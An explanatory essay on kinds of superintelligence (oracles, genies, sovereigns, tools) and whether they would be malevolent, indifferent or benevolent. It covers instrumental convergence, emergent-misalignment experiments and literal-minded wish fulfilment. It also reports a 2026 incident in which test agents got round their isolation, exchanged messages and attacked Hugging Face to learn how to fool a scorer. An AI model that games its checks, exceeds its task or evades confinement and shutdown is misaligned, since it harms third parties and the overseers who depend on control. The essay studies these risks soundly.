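# Benevolent, malevolent or indifferent superintelligence, and the AI oracle as a single advisor

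## What oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools are

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. People often picture one by its attitude towards them, which might be malevolent (it wants people harmed), indifferent (it does not care about them either way) or benevolent (it wants them to do well). The best-known classification by job is in the tenth chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts possible systems into oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out commands; sovereigns, which act without waiting for commands; and tools, which compute and display results. Job and attitude vary separately, so a malevolent oracle and a benevolent sovereign are both coherent ideas.

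Bostrom concedes that his definition of superintelligence is vague. As Wilks (2019) quotes it in a Gresham College lecture, it covers intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Because the definition requires many domains, it excludes pocket calculators and chess programs, which have long beaten people in single ones. A system would qualify if it outdid the best virologists at virology, the best diplomats at diplomacy, and the best experts in most other fields.

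American government documents may use "Super Intelligence" to mean ordinary artificial intelligence, such as a spam filter. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The order applies to the executive branch's non-statutory documents, and for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, according to a law firm's briefing, Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

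### Goals, agents and two theses about them

An agent is a system that chooses actions in order to bring about outcomes, as a chess program does when it picks moves that lead to checkmate. The outcome it steers towards is its goal. Decision theorists write a goal as a utility function, $U$, which gives each possible outcome $o$ a number, higher for outcomes that rank higher by that agent's lights. The agent then scores each available action $a$ by its expected utility,

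$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o),$$

which is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome. It takes the action with the highest score. Suppose $U$ is minus the number of deaths in an epidemic. A vaccination campaign that leaves exactly 100 people dead scores −100. One with even odds of 0 or 300 deaths scores −150, so the agent picks the first.

An AI doesn't need feelings to be an oracle, genie, sovereign or tool. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) considered the objection that nobody can properly motivate a machine because machines feel no pleasure or pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. (He added that machines might turn out to feel pleasure and pain.) In the same way, saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it behaves as if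 it did.

Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) describes a final goal as an agent's reason for being, to which it tailors everything else it does. An instrumental goal is a means to a final one. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) sets out two theses about how these goals relate to intelligence. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An enormously capable machine might have as its only final goal calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

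Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could have that skill and still spend its time counting sand, though many people's first reaction is that a truly intelligent being would see that this is pointless. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He may be irrational, but he can still be a superb planner. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to understand them. A critic could fairly say that much of this follows from the definition of intelligence. That seems to do little to weaken the thesis, because skill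 at planning is what would make such a machine powerful.

The thesis only covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals people will in fact build into machines. Bostrom allows some exceptions to it. A very unintelligent system could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also warns that the thesis does not mean anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. In 2012, before large language models, he made a separate guess that a simple goal like calculating digits of pi is probably easier to build in than concern for human welfare.

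The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that most final goals give an agent a reason to seek the same means. The machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them with more computers. Bostrom discusses five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. If an agent's goal lies in the future, the agent can usually help achieve it by still being around then, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

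A modest goal does not remove these reasons. An agent that has made exactly 32 paperclips, as it was meant to, cannot be entirely certain that all 32 meet the specification, so it spends resources on checking them repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as using resources carries no penalty and no other action scores higher.

Bostrom hedges this thesis too. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible. One with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one that arrives late among equally powerful rivals may find no resources left to take. Even someone who knows the means can't tell which particular steps a superintelligence would choose. Stephen Omohundro called the same tendencies "basic drives" in 2008. Bostrom avoided the phrase because it suggests an inner urge. He notes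 that people have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### One request, four machines

*Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, collects Bostrom's definitions of the four types, which he calls castes. The differences are clearest when all four machines receive the same request to end an epidemic.

An oracle only answers questions. In an epidemic, it would return text, perhaps a vaccine design with a schedule for who should get the first doses. People would then decide whether to believe it, and people would make the vaccine and give the injections. If nobody acted, the epidemic would continue. To the people who consult it and act on its answers, an oracle is an advisor. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum where much of this debate took place, distinguishes between systems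 that work out what people ought to do, systems that answer a specific question, and systems that predict further data from a given body of data.

A genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next. If told to end an epidemic, it would buy the materials, run the factories, ship the doses and stop when the epidemic was over. Bostrom prefers a genie that tries to follow the intention behind a command to one that follows the exact words. He also suggests a preview function, with which the genie describes what it will do before it acts.

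A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue broad and possibly long-term aims. If human health were among those aims, it would probably have started on the epidemic before anyone asked. Afterwards it would move on to the next disease or the water supply, and it might treat the request as information about what people want rather than as an order. The name sounds grand, but Grace points out that an AI working in an office would count as a sovereign, as would any human being if humans were artificial.

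A tool is software that computes and displays results and is not built to pursue goals. Somebody has to turn a request like "End this epidemic" into a calculation it can run, such as the projected number of infections under each of forty vaccination schedules, and then read the results and choose a schedule. The EA Forum's entry on tool AI records the claim that tools pose fewer risks than agents. Bostrom doubts that the difference would remain at high levels of capability. In *Superintelligence 16*, a reader summarizes his argument as saying that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal.

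A machine does not have to be superintelligent to belong to one of these types. Bostrom counts the calculator as an oracle, superintelligent in one narrow field. A member of Grace's reading group suggested that a search engine is also an oracle, a GPS driving assistant is a genie and a self-driving car is a sovereign. The self-driving car is a debatable example because the passenger tells it where to go.

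The categories also overlap in other ways. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classes oracles as a subtype of genie, which makes sense if answering a question counts as a task. Bostrom thinks the distinction between genies and sovereigns is slight, and that each type could more or less imitate the others. People can carry out an oracle's plans step by step, a genie can obey a command to answer a question, and a sovereign can aim to obey people. In the long run, then, the types are about equally powerful. They differ in how much control they leave with people and how much of human values they have to contain, and Bostrom thinks their ranking by safety is less obvious than it looks.

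### What a machine can do and what it wants

The two broad ways to keep any of these systems from doing harm are capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Keeping a dog on a lead is like capability control, and training it to stay close is like motivation selection.

For an oracle, capability control means physical or digital confinement, so that its answers are its only effect on the world. Motivation selection means giving it an aim such as answering truthfully and otherwise leaving the world as it is. Confinement works whatever the oracle's goals are, but only while the oracle is unable to get around it, so it becomes less reliable as the oracle becomes more capable. A good motive does not weaken in that way, but designers have to give the oracle the right one and have some way to check that they did.

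Oracles suit confinement unusually well because they need so few powers to do their job. *From Superinelligence*, a set of reader's notes on Bostrom's book, records his view that confinement applies fully to oracles, as does domesticity, his term for giving the machine modest motives. A genie suits confinement less well. If its owners confine it tightly enough to feel safe, they might as well deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints, which would make it an oracle. Neither confinement nor domesticity restrains the operator, the person or group that controls the AI and decides what to ask it, so an oracle that works exactly as its designers intended can still serve bad ends.

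### How the idea of an oracle developed

LessWrong credits Bostrom with the name "Oracle AI", but Good had already used the word "oracles" in his 1962 essay. He imagined machines that would make useful political and economic suggestions. They would need to do this to make up for problems their own existence had caused, such as overpopulation after they eliminated disease. He wanted the world to end up with only one of "these futuristic oracles", run by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He guessed the date would be 1978.

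The idea took its famous form three years later, when *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Good argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

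People who quote the passage often drop the condition, as a Gizmodo article observes. Leaving it out changes the meaning a good deal. Good's plan is to ask the machine how to control it, which makes the machine the first case of a superintelligent advisor in the modern sense. It is an odd case, because people could rely on the machine's answer only if it were already well-behaved enough to answer honestly. Good did not think waiting was safe either, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

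Later writers questioned this condition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that a machine like the one Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asked whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers, and whether it cares about them as its users do.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early draft from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, describes genies and sovereigns as obviously dangerous and oracles as apparently more benign. It does not call oracles safe, because an oracle could manipulate people, or they could come to depend so heavily on its answers that they would not dare to switch it off. Part of its case for building oracles anyway is that people with different values would agree on what a safe one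 is. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and environmentalists would each build their own values into a "safe" autonomous AI, but they would all describe a safe oracle as a system that stays confined and answers accurately.

The draft supports this with a rough measure, Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. Human values need a long description, while "answer accurately" appears to need only a short one. On that basis, it estimates that a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle, but advises readers not to take the argument too literally.

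Its fuller companion, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a peer-reviewed paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, weakens that argument somewhat. It assumes an AI of human level or above that its operators can reset, and whose knowledge of the world sits in a separate store that it can read but not alter. Even then, they argue, nobody can define an "accurate answer" for a machine that has no grasp of human concepts. For example, whether an epidemic is over depends on what counts as a case, in which population, and how long a lull has to last, none of which can be determined from physics. An oracle could meet a purely physical standard of accuracy by listing the position of every virus particle, but the list would be useless to the person asking.

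Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that building an oracle that can take any question in ordinary language is "AI-complete", or as hard as building general AI, and that whoever managed it could probably also build a machine with a decent understanding of what people intend. This weakens the draft's argument but doesn't defeat it, because understanding a concept is different from sharing a value. A libertarian and a communist, for example, can agree on what a case of measles is despite their different values.

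The draft calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. The abstract of *Thinking inside the box* says only that this limited form of AI "might be safer than unrestricted AI", and adds that it remains potentially dangerous. Both claims rest on conceptual analysis done when no such system existed to test, and that analysis supports only the weaker wording.

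## Malevolent, indifferent or benevolent: what each picture predicts

Suppose health officials ask three oracles for a vaccine against an epidemic. A malevolent oracle would look for a design that passes every trial and causes harm years later. An indifferent one has some other final goal, perhaps high ratings from the officials. It would return whatever design earned high ratings, even if the vaccine stopped working once the ratings were in. A benevolent one would return the best vaccine it could find, though it might withhold information from the officials for their own good.

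| | Malevolent | Indifferent | Benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the motive | Builders who want harm, a reversed reward, or training that brings out a villain's manner | Almost any goal that leaves people out | Designers who manage to build it in |
| Expected behavior | Harm for its own sake, probably hidden at first | Harm as a side effect, and cooperation while it pays | Help, including help that people don't want |
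| Safeguards | Confinement, independent checks, control over who builds AI | Goals that include people, limits on resources, or not building it | Careful choice of values, and a human veto |
| What people tend to overlook | Harm without hostility | Bad operators, and partial concern for people | Honest mistakes, lost control, and bad operators |

### Where malevolence could come from

Armstrong defends a version of the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. The thesis allows for a machine whose goal is human suffering, but somebody or something would still have to give the machine that goal.

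In *Unethical Research* (2016), Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy considered who might build a malevolent machine on purpose. They observed that security experts publish attacks as well as defenses, but as far as they knew, nobody had published anything on how to design such a machine. Their list of possible builders includes armies, governments, corporations, criminals and doomsday cults. Most of these would not want a machine that is malevolent towards everyone. An army, for example, wants to harm its enemies and keep its own side safe. A machine that does this on command is obedient, and the danger comes from its operator, so the remedy in that case is to control who builds and runs such systems.

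A programming error could also give a machine a harmful goal. If designers write a utility function $U$ that captures what people value, but mistakenly put a minus sign in front of it, the agent maximizes $-U$. It is as competent as before, but it ranks highest the outcome its designers ranked lowest.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a similar bug at OpenAI. Researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that human raters would like, when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The same bug also reversed the sign of a second term, meant to keep the text close to natural language, so the model stayed fluent instead of producing gibberish. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered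 the problem when it had finished.

They suggested giving raters an emergency stop, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt an assembly line. The fault was obvious to anyone who looked, but a cleverer system might be able to hide one. The accident also depended on the reward being fairly good before its sign flipped. The better a reward captures what people hate, the more precisely a system trained on the flipped version is steered towards it.

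### Malice that nobody asked for

Since 2025 the malevolent picture has had some experimental support. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole but no warning about it. They then asked the model about unrelated things, such as what it would wish for, and about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the worst: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated wiping out humanity.

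Betley and colleagues found no such effect when the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for educational purposes. This suggests that the apparent bad faith of the answers mattered, not just the code. The result also differs from a jailbreak, in which a user talks a model out of its rules. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that these models can still refuse a direct request for something harmful while giving alarming answers to open-ended questions.

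Researchers at OpenAI then got the same effect without any code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong advice produced more misalignment than the insecure code, though the researchers attributed this to how they generated the data. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than cartoonishly wrong advice. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first and running a Ponzi scheme second.

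To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features (2.1 million in this case). One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

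*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and traced such features to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Training on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. One reading is that a language model learns how villains talk from human writing, and narrow training then makes it talk that way.

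That explanation has critics. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) calls the original talk of a "malicious persona" vague. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to realign the models almost at once, but after the researchers evened out the length of the answers in the training data, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

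Domingues and colleagues object to summarizing a model's misbehavior as a single percentage. They scored eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, for eight behaviors, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy). Models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Only one of the eight behaviors, anti-human sentiment, is close to what most people mean by malevolence.

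It is also uncertain how easily developers can fix the problem. Wang and colleagues reported that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such remedies can hide it instead. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they prompted the model to format its answers as Python, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when code made up only 20% of the mixture. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code did not remove the effect either.

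In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous recipes, all for fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An oracle with a fault like this could pass a general safety test and still give dangerous answers on one subject.

These experiments count nasty answers to short questions. They don't establish that a system has a lasting plan to hurt people, but they do show that malicious-looking behavior doesn't require a malicious designer. Someone who expects malice has good reason to confine the system, check its answers independently and look for signs of hostility. But looking for hostility can lead people to mistake a polite system for a safe one.

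### Harm without hostility

The standard example of indifference is the paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom described in a 2003 paper. Let its utility function be $U(o)=n(o)$, the number of paperclips in outcome $o$, with no term for people. A plan that yields a trillion and one paperclips and leaves nobody alive then scores higher than a plan that yields a trillion and leaves everybody alive. Instrumental convergence explains why the machine would have reason to choose plans like the first without disliking anyone. People use metal and energy that could go into paperclips, and they might switch the machine off.

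Few people who use this argument expect anyone to build a machine that makes endless paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on how developers train AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals down, and the resulting drives may make it behave quite differently once it has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution, which favored people who had surviving children but produced people who use contraception and enjoy calorie-free sweeteners.

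A superintelligence's goals could be elaborate and still be worthless. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, part of the book's online supplement, tells a parable in which a superintelligence burns the Earth for fuel and fills whole galaxies with puppet shows, all of them different, with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would welcome a future that humans share with strange new minds, but they don't expect a rushed superintelligence to produce one. They recommend backing off from building superintelligence for the foreseeable future.

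One weak point is the assumption of complete indifference. A superintelligence that cared even slightly about people might spare the Earth, because it would need to give up only a tiny part of the resources it could reach. A character in the parable offers a possible answer, that humans would never set aside a spare galaxy for titanium cubes. But humans don't care about titanium cubes at all, while they care enough about pandas to pay to protect them. Much therefore depends on whether training on human writing leaves an AI with a little concern for people or none. The experiments with villainous personas show that such training passes on some human attitudes, but not that it passes on the right ones.

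The picture can also distract from whoever operates the machine. A machine that does exactly what a tyrant orders may be indifferent to everyone, but the tyrant is the immediate problem for its victims.

### The objection that rivals often coexist

The way people treat other species gives some grounds for optimism about creatures with conflicting aims. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. They avoid jellyfish because swimming away is easier than exterminating them, and they mostly ignore plankton. On this view, a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. More power alone would not change that, because it makes cooperating with people and avoiding them easier, as well as killing them.

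The examples show that a conflict of aims is not enough to produce a catastrophe, but they depend on the weaker party having something to offer, being hard to fight or not being in the way. Bees would lose some of their protection if cheap machines pollinated better. People have harmed many rainforest species without being hostile to them, because they wanted the land. An AI that can talk to people could trade with them more easily than people can trade with ants, but it may also be able to build machines to do the work it would otherwise have to hire people for.

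Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that a resource-hungry superintelligence that arrived first could use its advantage to dominate everything within reach and prevent other civilizations from arising there. Bees and people did not come to coexist under those conditions. The coexistence argument is most convincing for AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans or whose goals need few resources, and least convincing for a far more powerful system that can always use more.

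### Whether benevolence comes with intelligence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways greater intelligence might lead to kindness and find all of them insufficient or unlikely without deliberate design. This counts against the common hope that a machine smarter than everyone would also see why it should treat people well.

The simplest reason for an agent to be kind is that others can watch it, reward it when it helps and punish it when it doesn't. This works between rough equals, but people may be unable to reward or punish a superintelligence in any way that matters to it. An agent might instead become lastingly kind because others prefer to deal with someone who stays kind when nobody is watching. That gives little protection if the others can't tell real kindness from pretense, or if the agent expects to stop needing them. Finally,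 an agent might come to value human welfare for its own sake, as people sometimes do when they mature, but instrumental convergence gives it a reason to keep the goals it already has.

In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, a response to a talk by Fox, Cannon (2010) accepts the conclusion that people should engineer benevolence into a superintelligence, but doubts some of the steps leading to it. Fox had used the treatment of horses to show that benevolence cannot depend much on usefulness. Cannon answers that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. This is true of people, but horses got better treatment because humans had sympathy for them, not because they bargained for it, and a machine may lack that sympathy.

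Cannon also asks whether a mind that destroyed the conditions under which its goal makes sense would count as superintelligent. Curing cancer, for example, requires patients. The mind would still count if its goal were only to reduce cancer cases to zero. A genie could misread a wish for zero cases in the same way, by eliminating the patients.

### Mothers, babies and a machine that pities everyone

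Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, suggested at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that developers give AI maternal instincts. He said that a baby and its mother are the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted that he did not know how to build such instincts technically.

Maternal instincts would have the same advantage over confinement as any other good motive. They might also last, because whatever makes a bad goal hard to change would protect a good one too. A mother who loves her child doesn't usually want to stop. The comparison is less comforting about control, since a baby can summon its mother, but she decides what it eats, where it sleeps and whom it meets. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to Hinton's framing at the time and called for AI that preserves human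 dignity and agency. A mother's love is also partial, so a great deal would depend on whom the machine regarded as its child.

In a 2017 essay for the website Edge, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagined a superintelligence that knows more than any human about facts and ethics, and that sincerely wants the best for conscious beings. It puts preventing suffering ahead of creating pleasure. It finds that conscious life on Earth contains more suffering than joy, and that evolution has given living things a bias towards existing that stops them from seeing this. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, the machine concludes that it would be kindest if there were no more conscious beings on the planet. Metzinger called the scenario "benevolent artificial anti-natalism", after the view that it is wrong to bring new beings into existence, and offered it as an aid to thought rather than a forecast.

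The conclusion fails if joy can make up for suffering, or if a person's wish to go on living matters in itself. But the machine would attribute these objections to people's bias towards existing, so it would not treat them as evidence that it had made a mistake. Even someone who trusts a machine's intentions therefore has grounds to want a veto that holds when the machine is sure it is right, although people could then veto good advice too.

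### The motives behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, roughly 700 of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart but that had found a way to exchange messages. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, reported that the agents attacked to steal the test's answers.

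METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a more roundabout motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed an automatic scorer would check their method, and they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI was not running any such check.

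METR looked at 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. Of these, 97 joined to get access to the scorer or information about it, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons, but about 60 seemed to join mainly for the scorer.

The malevolent picture fits this badly. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to deceive people, and it does not list harming Hugging Face among their motives. Indifference fits much better, because the company was just a place where useful information might be. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, one reader described the agents as working backwards from the rather dull goal of passing the task, with no interest in what the people who set it really wanted.

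Some details complicate that verdict. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that had proposed it complied. A completely indifferent machine would have had no reason to hesitate, so the agents may be better described as having weak scruples that seldom affected what they did.

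Some agents also showed something like loyalty, giving up their own chance of passing so that other agents could learn from the attempt. A few considered telling humans about the misconduct, but METR found none that did. Hinton's proposal depends on AI caring about humans, but these agents mostly showed concern for other agents.

This evidence is limited because METR used AI models to sort the motives and did not have time to check the results in detail. Its main analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR could not question the model responsible for most of the remaining activity. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and some LessWrong readers objected to calling the investigation independent.

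The report also doesn't establish where the motives came from, because their origin in training was outside its scope. They may have arisen because the agents learned to cheat during training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose when models began "reward hacking", or earning reward in ways their designers did not intend, but not in models that never learned to do this. In tests by Wang and colleagues, reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment.

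The lack of hostility is not very reassuring. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. That is a contestable personal judgment about future systems. She also makes an observation that is harder to dismiss, which is that the agents were not trying very hard to hide from people, but it seems they easily could have if they had focused on it.

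### Planning for an enemy, and supposing a friend

Security engineers usually design for an intelligent enemy, and there is a good argument for doing the same with AI. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to a system, and $H(a)$ the harm that action $a$ would do. If the design guarantees that

$$H(a)\le h \quad\text{for every } a\in A,$$

then the harm from any one action stays within $h$ whatever the system wants. A design that can survive malice can therefore also survive indifference or clumsiness.

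This reasoning applies to limits on what a system can do, but not to defenses that look for hostile intent. A monitor that only looked for plots against people might have flagged little in most of the Hugging Face transcripts. The guarantee also has the usual weakness of confinement, since a capable system may find an action that its designers left out of $A$. For example, OpenAI's agents talked to one another even though OpenAI intended them to be unable to.

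Assuming that the oracle is malevolent also has a drawback, because officials could then use its vaccine design only after checking it by means the oracle cannot influence. That is practical when checking is much easier than inventing, as it is for many mathematical proofs. It is harder for a vaccine whose harm might take twenty years to appear.

Assuming that an advisor means well helps identify the dangers that don't depend on its motives, though it would be reckless to build anything on that assumption. An advisor that aims to give true and helpful answers, and has no hidden aim, can still misunderstand the question, get the facts wrong or give a correct answer to an operator who means harm. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen goes further and thinks that motives are the wrong thing to focus on.

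## The genie, and why carrying out a wish requires values

A genie, which carries out one command and then waits for the next, can do a great deal of harm while obeying. Folklore has many examples, such as King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then turned his bread, his wine and his daughter to gold. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought such stories described a real engineering problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) retells "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and his family receives it from his son's employer after the son dies in a factory accident.

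### How a command fails

A machine cannot search for "an end to the epidemic" until somebody, or the machine itself, turns those words into a rule for scoring outcomes. Suppose the rule gives higher scores for fewer reported cases. The machine then looks for the plan with the highest score. Vaccination would take a year to bring reported cases down to zero, but closing every testing laboratory would do it within days, so the machine closes the laboratories.

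In symbols, let $V(o)$ be how good outcome $o$ is for the person who gave the command, and $C(o)$ the score that the criterion gives it. The machine chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_a \sum_o P(o\mid a)\,C(o),$$

and $V$ appears nowhere in the formula. Anything that matters to the person but is missing from $C$ is safe only as long as sacrificing it would not raise the score. A weak search may do no damage, because it finds only the ordinary plans that people had in mind when they chose the criterion. A stronger search also finds plans that nobody thought of, and there $C$ and $V$ can come apart. A more capable genie therefore needs a better criterion.

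Wiener's own example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the rules for winning don't match what the country really wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing national survival. Since a fast machine may finish before anyone realizes they need to switch it off, he wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

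Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this "the old King Midas problem" in an article by the Future of Life Institute. The article describes a hypothetical household robot that is asked for a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house, and cooks the owner's cat. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people set an objective and the machine optimizes it. This works for Go, where the rules fully define winning. Outside such games, he thinks there is very little chance of writing down a complete and correct objective.

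### The mother in the burning building

The most detailed account of a failed wish is Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In it, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't go in after her. You have an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that resets time until an outcome you specify occurs. It has no mind and doesn't understand English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to favor futures in which she is further from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

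The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and it almost always resets a future in which the user presses the button. But if a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button, the pump does not reset that future, because the user never pressed it.

If you amend the wish to rule out explosions, your mother could instead fall from a second-story window and break her neck. Each new clause rules out one more disaster you have thought of, but you can't think of them all. You also want her not to be burned or traumatized. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though you would rather avoid it, but not the death of a neighbor. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. He grants that a finite description of that morality exists, but he expects it to be long. A genie would be safe only if it judged outcomes as you do, and you could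 then simply tell it to do what you should wish for.

How badly the pump behaves depends on how hard its settings push, which weakens the conclusion somewhat. If $P(o)$ is the ordinary probability of an outcome and $r(o)$ the chance that the pump resets it, repeated resetting gives a new probability

$$P'(o)\propto P(o)\,[1-r(o)].$$

Suppose a firefighter's rescue is ordinarily 100,000 times as likely as a gas explosion. If the settings make the explosion ten times as likely as the rescue to survive a reset, the rescue is still 10,000 times as likely overall. If they make it a million times as likely to survive, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue. A gentle wish can therefore be fairly safe without containing a whole morality. But it mostly delivers things that were likely to happen anyway, and people want a genie for unlikely things, such as a cure for a disease that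 no laboratory has been able to cure.

### Obeying the letter and obeying the intention

More careful wording does not solve the problem, because ordinary requests depend on knowledge that nobody states. The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan illustrate this with an exchange from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes. When they can't find it, they learn that the water is in the cells of the eggplant.

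In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) describe two ways an obedient machine can go wrong. It may take a request too literally and deliver the wrong thing, such as a coffee plantation for someone who wants a cup of coffee. Or it may deliver the right thing by harmful means, such as breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. Better reading comprehension would prevent the first error but not the second, because in the second case the machine interpreted the request correctly.

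A genie that follows intentions needs a model of what people value, so it can recognize plans they would reject. It also needs a reason to avoid those plans. A con artist may understand his victim's wishes better than her friends do and use that knowledge to rob her.

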